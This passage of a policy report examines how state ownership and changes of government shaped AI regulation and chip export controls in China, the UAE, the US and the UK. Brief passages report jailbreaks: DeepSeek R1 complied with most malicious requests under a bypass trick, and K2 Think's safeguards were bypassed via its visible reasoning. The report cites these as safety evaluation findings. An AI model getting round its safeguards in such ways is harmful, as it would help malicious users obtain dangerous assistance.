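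These tests are substantive, and few governments require as much before release, but they mostly cover what a model might tell the public. A developer can train a more dangerous model, or use it internally, without registering anything. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that one version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The gap is too wide to dismiss, even though the center works for a rival government and tested the downloadable model rather than DeepSeek's own service.

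China has also required companies since September 2025 to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time and calls for better risk monitoring and ethical standards. The State Council put a draft of a comprehensive AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023 and 2024 but left it off in 2025, so elections are not the only reason governments postpone AI legislation.

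China addresses the more extreme risks mainly in voluntary documents. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, promised through an industry alliance to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about them. Zhipu had already joined the international commitments developers made in Seoul that May. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and AI assistance with biological and nuclear weapons, but places no legal duty on developers.

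### Whether ownership explains the safety choices

Ownership explains little of this pattern. The registration rule applies equally to DeepSeek and to China Telecom, a state-owned company that trains its own models. The three developers in the table signed the same domestic promises despite having very different owners. The rules were also in place before state investors bought into DeepSeek. The scope of the rules fits the government's long-standing concern with public opinion much better than it fits differences in who owns the developers.

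One possible exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the consultancy Concordia AI, setting out thresholds for cyber attacks, biological weapons, mass persuasion and loss of control. It later reported tests of leading models against the framework. None of the three companies had published anything so detailed at the time. State backing may have helped, because the laboratory doesn't depend on selling a product. But its researchers may have been more interested in the subject, and a private institute with a generous donor could have done the same work.

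A better comparison would run the same tests on models from China Telecom, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and record how long each company delayed a release to fix problems found in testing. Developers rarely publish those delays. DeepSeek's new state shareholders could ask about them, but they have no votes in the partnership, so they would depend on Liang's willingness to answer.

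## State-owned AI developers in the United Arab Emirates

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the state owns or controls the main AI developers, and no election can remove the government. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, who since 2022 has been Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed of Abu Dhabi. Citizens selected by the rulers elect half of an advisory council. This system should make it easy for the government to choose a long-term AI strategy and keep to it, and the UAE has largely kept to its aims. However, its developers rely on American chips, and the US government decides how many they get.

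### Who owns and directs the developers

The largest developer is G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres, sells cloud computing and trains models. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls it, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, citing Bloomberg, lists Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala as other investors. Mubadala's shares make G42 at least partly state-owned. Tahnoon's interest is harder to classify because he is a royal, an official and an investor.

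Tahnoon also chairs MGX, an investment company that G42 and Mubadala founded in 2024. MGX buys stakes in AI companies and data centres, many of them American, but doesn't train models. It has raised $49 billion through an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*. MGX answers to a single chair, unlike Chinese guidance funds, which spread decisions among many cities and ministries.

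The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the clearest case of public ownership. It is the research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, has no outside shareholders, and develops the Falcon models, which anyone can download.

A separate council has set Abu Dhabi's AI policy since January 2024. Tahnoon also chairs it. Its first members included G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and the official in charge of TII's parent body, so the people who run the developers also help write the policy.

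### From public services to data centres

The UAE published its first AI strategy in October 2017 and appointed a minister for AI the same month. The strategy focused mostly on using AI in government services, transport, health and education. A longer version in 2019 set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2031, and Abu Dhabi opened an AI research university, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

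TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September, when it was one of the largest models available for download. TII trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud, so the state institute's flagship model depended on two American companies. Its later Falcon models have been much smaller. In September 2025 the university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and in January 2026 the university released a version built on its own base model. None of these models matched the best American models of its time.

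Since 2024 the emphasis has moved to computing power and shares in foreign developers. Ata's *UAE receives first batch of advanced American AI chips* reports that the UAE's ambassador said at a Washington conference in May 2026 that technology in Abu Dhabi could eventually serve nearly half the world's population. The UAE has aimed to earn money from something other than oil, and has relied on state capital, since 2017. The product has changed from better public services to models, and then to data centres for other developers' models.

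G42's choice of foreign partners changed most abruptly. The company had used Huawei equipment and owned a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. By 2024 it had given up both under pressure from the US government, which owned none of its shares.

### What Microsoft's investment required

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. US officials helped negotiate the terms, which required G42 to remove Chinese equipment, run its services on Microsoft's cloud and follow security rules for the American technology it received. Microsoft could seek financial penalties for breaches through arbitration in London. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) describes a related understanding between G42 and the US government, under which the company stopped working with China in return for access to chips.

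The episode tests the claim that state ownership makes a developer easier to direct. Abu Dhabi's leaders could get G42 to drop its Chinese partners within months because one man ran the company and advised the president on security. But the demand came from the US, which didn't need to own G42 because it controlled a supply that the company couldn't replace. Huawei later tried to sell the UAE its own AI chips, ServerNews reports, but the ambassador told his Washington audience that the country did not intend to switch to other systems.

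Johannes Späth of the Austrian Institute for International Affairs calls this position "managed dependency". In *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), he argues that no state outside the US and China can secure every layer of AI technology for itself, however much it spends, so these states must choose which dependence to accept and on what terms. The UAE fits this description well, because it has more money to spend on AI than almost any country of its size, yet the money has mostly improved its bargaining position.

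### The campus and the chips

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced their largest deal so far, a campus of data centres with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). G42 leads the project's consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One part of the campus, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE, involves several American companies, including Nvidia as chip supplier.

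*Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that six months passed before the US authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42. According to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*, Peng Xiao said that the approval came with security conditions and that G42 already had safeguards against diversion of the chips and unauthorised remote access. The ambassador announced the first delivery in May 2026, a year after the campus was announced.

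By then the UAE was at war, and Iranian drones had struck Amazon data centres there and in Bahrain. Work on Stargate UAE "never stopped", an executive told El Colombiano for *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, and the first 200 megawatts (MW) were almost finished. But the government was reconsidering how and where to build the rest, and may split the campus across several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In late October it was still unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

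The war also loosened the American controls. The UAE joined the strikes on Iran, and in July 2026 the Commerce Department moved it into a group of close allies for export purposes. It is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export control regimes, as The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* points out. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now buy advanced AI chips without a licence:

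| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment under the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Licence-free, with no end date |
| State-owned corporations | Not covered by the agencies' approval |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Licence-free until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | Licence-free, with no end date |
| MGX | Needs licences, but Washington intends to favour its applications |

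To keep their status after April 2027, G42 and Core42 must become US companies or apply for a new approval. In *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026), export control specialists said they had never seen such a condition and didn't know what would satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority of its shares. Emirati officials have indicated that they plan a majority American-owned company, and Bloomberg reported exploratory talks in September. If the sale goes ahead, the UAE will give up control of its leading AI developer to keep it supplied.

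### How a US election reaches Abu Dhabi

Under President Biden, the US let Microsoft ship chips equivalent to about 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE. The Trump administration repealed Biden's planned limits on chip exports and announced the campus, then licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in one decision in September 2025. The UAE's own leaders had not changed, but the country went from negotiating over limited shipments to planning one of the world's largest computing sites.

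The election was probably only part of the cause. Emirati officials had already been lobbying for chips in the last two years of Biden's term, and the Microsoft agreement shows that his administration was willing to trade. Trump's officials also kept the licence requirement for G42 for almost 18 months, then lifted it after the UAE fought beside the US.

The Trump family's financial ties to the UAE also make the change in policy harder to interpret. Four days before Trump's inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company recently started by the Trump family. MGX then used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the official in charge of export controls told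 Congress that he had not discussed the chips with the family or the company. If the payments did influence the policy, the change owed more to the particular president than to his party's programme, and the theory of partisan cycles does not describe changes of that kind.

Commerce issued the July rule without public notice or comment, and it took effect at once. The next president could reverse the policy just as quickly by the same procedure. Democrats in Congress have already attacked the UAE's ties to the Trump family, so the investments that may have helped Abu Dhabi under Trump could count against it under a later president.

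Peng Xiao expected to add 200 to 500 MW a quarter after the first phase of the campus. If that phase finishes at the end of 2026, the remaining 4.8 GW would take until the spring of 2029 at the faster rate and the end of 2032 at the slower one. At either rate, the winner of the November 2028 U.S. presidential election will take office before the campus is complete.

In the simple model of an incumbent's time horizon, a ruler who is sure to stay in power acts whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. For a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the benefit depends on whether the United States keeps supplying chips under its next president. If the data centre costs 1 and is worth 1.5 with chips and nothing without them, even a ruler for life should build it only if the chance of continued supply is at least two-thirds. The UAE can improve its odds by letting American companies run part of the data centre and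 by investing in American developers, which gives people in Washington a reason to keep supplying chips.

### What G42's safety framework commits it to

G42 and TII both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, which included a promise to publish a safety framework. G42 published its own in February 2025. It covers two dangers, help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and G42 may add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation later. When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to apply stronger safeguards from two scales:

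| Level | Safeguards on use | Safeguards against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protection | Few, and open release is possible |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts, alerts for odd behaviour | Access controls and simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing and release in stages | Encryption, with several people needed to grant access |
| 4 | Maximum | Maximum |

G42 must restrict deployment if it can't reach the required level of safeguards for a model's use, and pause further development of the model if it can't reach the required level against theft. These commitments are comparable in form to those of American developers. They also limit open release to models without significant security risks, which may become awkward for a company that joined Nvidia's alliance for open models in July 2026. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes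 Peng Xiao calling open frontier models "essential".

G42 is mostly responsible for checking its own compliance with its Frontier AI Safety Framework. The state news agency's announcement, carried in Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025), promised independent governance, but Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 unveils AI safety framework* reports that senior executives lead the board that oversees the framework. The company also promised internal audits, annual external reviews and annual public reports, but none of these would let an outsider stop a release. Microsoft can ask questions from its board seat, and US officials can inspect how G42 protects its chips. However, the American conditions mainly concern leaks to China, so a model could meet all of them and still help someone make a weapon.

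Neither G42 nor TII is widely known to have delayed or restricted a model on safety grounds. TII did limit commercial hosting of Falcon 180B, but to protect its business. The lack of delays is weak evidence of carelessness, since models some way behind the frontier may never have been capable enough to warrant one. K2 Think gives more reason for concern because, within hours of its release, a researcher at the security firm Adversa AI bypassed its safeguards using its visible reasoning, which revealed the rules it was following.

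METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with frontier safety policies. G42 is one of them, and nearly all the others are private American companies. TII is not on the list, although it is under the same government as G42 and made the same promise in Seoul. Unlike TII, G42 has foreign shareholders and customers to reassure. This comparison covers only two developers, but it suggests that outside pressure contributed more to G42's framework than state ownership did.

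### Speed and scrutiny

Supporters of the Emirati model point to energy. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). State-backed bodies can plan the power stations and data centres together, while a private developer in most countries would have to negotiate separately with a utility, a regulator and its investors. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). British ministers, by comparison, spent seven months deciding whether to make a second payment to Inmos.

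Abu Dhabi has an advantage where it controls all the parts of a project, but it could do little to shorten the year between announcing the campus and receiving the first chips.

The same arrangement leaves few people in a position to object. Tahnoon chairs the developer, the fund that invests in AI and the council that sets policy, and he is also responsible for national security. An Emirati regulator who wanted to delay a G42 model would be opposing the president's brother. In 2019 The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that the messaging app ToTok was a spying tool for the UAE government, an allegation no Emirati body had raised in public. G42 was a shareholder in the company behind the app, whose founders denied the claim.

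Scrutiny might also have improved the building plans, since an independent reviewer could have asked before construction whether to put 5 GW of computing on one site within range of Iranian drones. Private ownership did not prevent that mistake, as the data centres that Iran hit belonged to Amazon.

Selling a majority of G42 to Americans would bring in new overseers, including US courts and shareholders with the votes to replace managers. It would also damage one of the company's main products, the "sovereign AI" it sells to governments that want to keep control of their data. US law lets investigators with a warrant demand data from an American company wherever that data is stored.

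## The change of US president in January 2025

The election that eased the UAE's access to chips also changed AI policy within the United States. Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat, on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's main order on AI the same day. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising had seen agreements break in simulations when a Republican succeeded a Democrat. The real handover was more selective, and over the next two years the Trump administration ended developers' duty to report to the government, renamed the government's testing institute and kept most of the chip controls aimed at China.

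### What Biden's order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was 36 pages long and covered subjects from weapons to housing. The important part for frontier developers was section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The section applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping novices make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

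A company developing or planning to develop such a model had to report its training plans to the Commerce Department. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs), how it protected them from theft, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set a more precise definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster of that size running at its theoretical maximum would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

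Biden's order only required companies to inform the government, so a developer could report alarming test results and still release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it, so the reporting requirement still depended on the order when Biden left office.

### The 59th item on a list

The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. Order 14110 was 59th on the list, and Trump gave no reason specific to AI for cancelling it. Of the 78 items, 67 were executive orders, about 41% of the 162 that Biden had signed. Most of Biden's executive orders therefore remained in force after Trump's first day, as Thrower's research would suggest.

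Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, which called some existing AI policies barriers to innovation and made American "global AI dominance" the aim of national policy (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to identify anything done under Biden's order that conflicted with this aim, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

Developers' reporting duties ended immediately because the government had never finalized a rule requiring the reports. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was probably the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting. The government therefore stopped requiring reports just as companies were starting to release models above the threshold. Commerce never published the reports it had received, so what the government lost is hard to measure.

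More of the rules for the government's own use of AI survived. Trump gave his budget office 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements came out in April 2025 and still require agencies to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects and monitor them.

### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, but no statute protected it. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the institute test their models before and after release. The institute's director left in February 2025, and that June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

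In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But CAISI stayed in NIST, and its job still included voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In his order, Biden had also asked for test results on self-replication, which Lutnick did not list. Lutnick mentioned covert behaviour only in connection with rival countries' models. He also told CAISI to oppose foreign regulations that burden American companies.

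MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. But Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition.

The testing record supports the first view. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. Carvao's view better fits the change in US cooperation with other countries on AI. In November 2024, the old institute hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. Three months later, the new administration refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

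### Eleven weeks between the vote and the handover

Biden's administration issued four large measures on AI hardware after it had lost the election:

- On 5 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing. The bureau, known as BIS, is the Commerce office that runs export controls.
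- On 14 January 2025 Biden signed Order 14141, which offered federal land for AI data centres.
- On 15 January BIS published the "diffusion rule", a worldwide system of licences for AI chips.
- On 16 January came the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which makes chip factories treat advanced chips as restricted unless they can show otherwise, for example because BIS has approved the designer.

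A new president can freeze rules that the previous administration has not yet published, as Trump did on his first day. Repealing a published rule normally requires a new one. An outgoing government that expects its successor to disagree therefore has a reason to publish quickly. Governments in Alesina and Tabellini's model borrow for a similar reason, to limit what their successors can spend.

The diffusion rule's timetable only partly fits this motive. The rule took effect immediately, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. The long delay would be an odd choice if Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, wanted to bind Trump's officials, because it left enforcement to them. She also said she expected that they might change the rule.

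The evidence that policy was timed to the election is weaker for the period before the vote. Biden had set most of the deadlines in Order 14110 a year earlier, and many fell in the summer of 2024. The administration may have held back the chip controls until after November to avoid a fight with industry during the campaign, which would fit an opportunistic cycle. But no official is known to have said so, and the equipment controls also required long talks with Japan and the Netherlands. The administration left the reporting rule unfinished, although completing it would have been the obvious way to protect the reporting duty from a new president.

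### How the diffusion rule ended

The diffusion rule divided countries into 19 low-risk destinations, 25 embargoed ones (including China) and a middle group of all others, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*. Low-risk countries could buy advanced chips almost freely, the middle group could buy up to a limit, and embargoed countries could buy practically none. The rule also imposed the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced models.

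Two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that officials would not enforce it. BIS objected to the rule's burden on companies and its effect on relations with dozens of countries that Biden had put in the second tier. It promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

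Neither came for 18 months. In June 2025 a former Commerce official said she would advise exporters to follow the rule as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). BIS sent a replacement for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026 GAO, Congress's audit office, decided that the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

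### What came back in November 2026

BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, in the same document that imposed new controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the repeal ended both the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. Instead, a supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that rents Chinese companies more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the diffusion rule had let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a small order, so Trump's version is stricter in this respect.

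The new rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for sales to the UAE unless the US has already approved the companies involved.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had also addressed rented computing, directing the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. In 2025, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* warned that repealing the diffusion rule would leave no export control on renting out chips. The Trump administration eventually closed much of that gap.

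The new rule may not be secure, however. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council as well as BIS, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

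Chip policy has already changed direction under Trump without an election. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a recent rule that extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. Two months later, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell certain chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. One condition was that shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of the product's US sales.

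### What the Action Plan kept

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) describes the plan as a wide-ranging outline of short- and medium-term steps, and argues that the US still lacked a comprehensive national strategy.

The plan had three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. It proposed to remove diversity, misinformation and climate change from NIST's guidance on AI risk, and to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. These proposals match the new administration's politics closely. But the plan also called for research on how models work internally and how to keep them under control. It asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it proposed stronger screening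 of synthetic DNA purchases. Biden's executive order had also promoted this screening as a defence against biological weapons.

Much of the safety agenda therefore survived as research and government testing, but the plan did not bring back the requirement to report training runs and test results.

On the same day, Trump revoked Biden's order on data centres and signed his own. He kept the offer of federal land but dropped Biden's conditions on clean power and labour standards.

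### Legal form compared with subject

| Measure | Legal form | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reporting duties | Executive order | Revoked on the first day |
| Federal land for data centres | Executive order | Replaced by a similar order |
| Safeguards for agencies' own AI | Budget office memos | Rewritten, with testing kept |
| AI Safety Institute | Body within NIST, no statute | Renamed and redirected |
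| Tests of developers' models | Voluntary agreements | Continued |
| Diffusion rule | Agency rule | Unenforced from May 2025, repealed in November 2026 |
| Checks on chip factories' customers | Agency rule | Kept and tightened |
| December 2024 equipment controls | Agency rule | Largely kept |
| National AI Initiative Act | Statute | Kept |
| CHIPS Act subsidies | Statute | Kept, with some money converted into the Intel stake |

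Legal form mostly explains how long a measure took to remove. Trump ended the reporting duties with one line, while the diffusion rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months. However, the government stopped enforcing the rule after four months, so the practical difference was smaller.

A rule's subject is a better predictor of whether it survived the change of president than its date or legal form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the diffusion rule and the rule on chip factories a day apart, in the same legal form. The diffusion rule limited sales to most of the world, including friendly countries, and Trump's officials shelved it. The factory rule, which survived, makes it harder for unapproved designers to get advanced chips made. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers more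 time to apply for approval. That November, BIS made the rule harder to evade, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In general, measures lasted if they restrained China or sped up construction, and ended if they put new duties on American companies or rationed chips to friendly countries. This pattern was drawn from the same ten measures it is meant to explain, so the next change of president will be a better test of it. It also doesn't account for whether a measure was compulsory or voluntary. The compulsory reporting of test results ended, while voluntary agreements to let the government run tests continued.

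Both statutes survived the change of president. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law in January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill that contained it. It remains in force, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, and both presidents' main AI orders use its definition of AI. But neither statute requires developers to test models or report dangers, and Congress had passed no other law that did, so the handover could not show whether a safety duty would last longer as a statute.

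### Party, DeepSeek or lobbying

The repeal of Order 14110 is the clearest partisan change. The Republican platform promised it in July 2024, so the promise cannot have been a response to DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released on the day of the repeal, or to the sharp fall in American technology shares a week later. Industry complaints may have helped to put the promise in the platform, but whether it was carried out depended on who won the election.

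The repeal of the diffusion rule is harder to attribute to the change of president. Nvidia and other companies had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), and BIS's reasons for dropping it resembled theirs. But Mondaq notes that some AI companies publicly supported the rule, so the administration was choosing between industry positions. The repeal also coincided with Trump's visit to the Gulf. Nvidia and AMD announced large sales to Saudi Arabia within hours, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*. A Democratic successor would have heard the same objections from chipmakers and allied governments, and might have softened the rule too.

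DeepSeek's success could support either loosening chip controls, because it suggested they were failing, or tightening them. On the day BIS shelved the diffusion rule, it warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting American chips train Chinese models. Those warnings are easier to connect to DeepSeek than the repeal is.

Events at Nvidia, rather than a change of party, were the immediate cause of the November 2026 rule. The rule came days after Jensen Huang's brief departure from the company, which had increased concern about Chinese access to its chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Morrison Foerster also mentions predictions of close scrutiny by Congress.

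### What developers kept doing

American developers continued their safety practices after the order was repealed. In February 2025, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft published the frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities that they had promised in Seoul the previous year. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google also kept testing models for dangerous capabilities.

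Some safety practices became less reliable. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a safety report on it. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying that it was not a frontier model. That month OpenAI also revised its safety framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This formally allows a race dynamic to lower safeguards, though the company said it would first check that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The repeal of Order 14110 is at most an indirect cause of these changes, since the order had never required public reports or set a minimum level of safeguards.

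California later restored some compulsory duties for AI developers. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ training operations as Biden's order. Trump could not revoke a state statute as he had revoked Order 14110, so in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, he signed his own order on government review of AI models.

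## New governments in the United Kingdom and South Korea

The US election of 2024 brought in a party that wanted fewer duties on AI developers, while elections in the United Kingdom and South Korea replaced conservative governments with centre-left ones that had promised a more active state. Labour won the British general election of 4 July 2024 after 14 years of Conservative government. Lee Jae-myung of South Korea's Democratic Party won a snap election on 3 June 2025, after the Constitutional Court removed President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. If AI policy follows a partisan cycle, both countries should now have stricter rules and more public ownership. Public investment rose in both, but the UK still has no law on frontier AI, and South Korea's law predates Lee's election.

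### The Edinburgh supercomputer

In October 2023 the Conservative technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced an £800 million supercomputer for the University of Edinburgh, according to UKTN (2024). It would have been the UK's first exascale machine, able to perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Labour cancelled the project four weeks after the election. By then the university had already built a £31 million facility for it, Times Higher Education reported.

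The cancelled funding totalled £1.3 billion. Besides the Edinburgh money, it included £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a network of public supercomputers for AI, according to Alliance News' *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding* (2024). Another £300 million for the network was not cut because the government had already distributed it, The Herald reported.

Labour said the Conservatives had promised the £1.3 billion without budgeting for it. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, told MPs that November that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). But Public Finance's *Treasury cancels £1bn AI investment* reports that the 2023 Budget had allocated £800 million to it. Both accounts can be true, because the Treasury had set departments' budgets only up to March 2025, and most of the money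 for a machine that takes years to build would have had to come from later budgets.

Ten months later, Labour changed its mind. In the June 2025 spending review, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh (Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025)). Labour also promised about £2 billion, more than it had cancelled, to expand the country's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

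Budget pressure explains this sequence better than party aims do. Labour never objected to public supercomputers, and a re-elected Conservative government would have had to find the same money. The election did make cancelling easier, because a new chancellor could blame the gap on her predecessors. The timing also resembles Nordhaus's opportunistic cycle, in which governments do unpopular things early in the term. However, the revival came four years before the next election was due, too early to win votes. As with Inmos, a new government delayed its predecessor's project for some months and then paid for it.

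### What happened to Labour's binding rules

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", whereas the Conservatives had preferred voluntary testing.

The promise weakened within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". A draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024, but none had appeared 20 months after the speech, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. The short bill originally planned would have required developers to submit their models to the government's AI institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that ministers delayed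 it to align with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. In June 2025 Kyle instead planned a "comprehensive" bill for the following session that would also settle a copyright dispute between AI companies and artists.

That session opened in May 2026 without an AI bill. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes the closest measure, a proposal for "sandboxes" in which businesses can test new products under relaxed rules.

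If the reported reason for the delay is right, the American election affected Britain's AI bill more than Britain's own election did. The UK's position would then resemble the UAE's, except that the UAE needed American chips and the UK wanted American investment. But the draft was already late when Trump took office in January 2025, and adding copyright to the bill would have slowed it under any US president.

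Voter opposition doesn't seem to have held up the British bill. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, which Mediafax also cites, 88% of respondents wanted the government to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a serious risk. A government timing its policies to win votes therefore had no obvious reason to avoid the bill. More likely, Labour could break its promise without losing many votes because few people base their vote on the issue.

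### A new prime minister without an election

In July 2026 Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour leader and prime minister. The handover involved no general election or change of governing party, which makes it a useful comparison with 2024.

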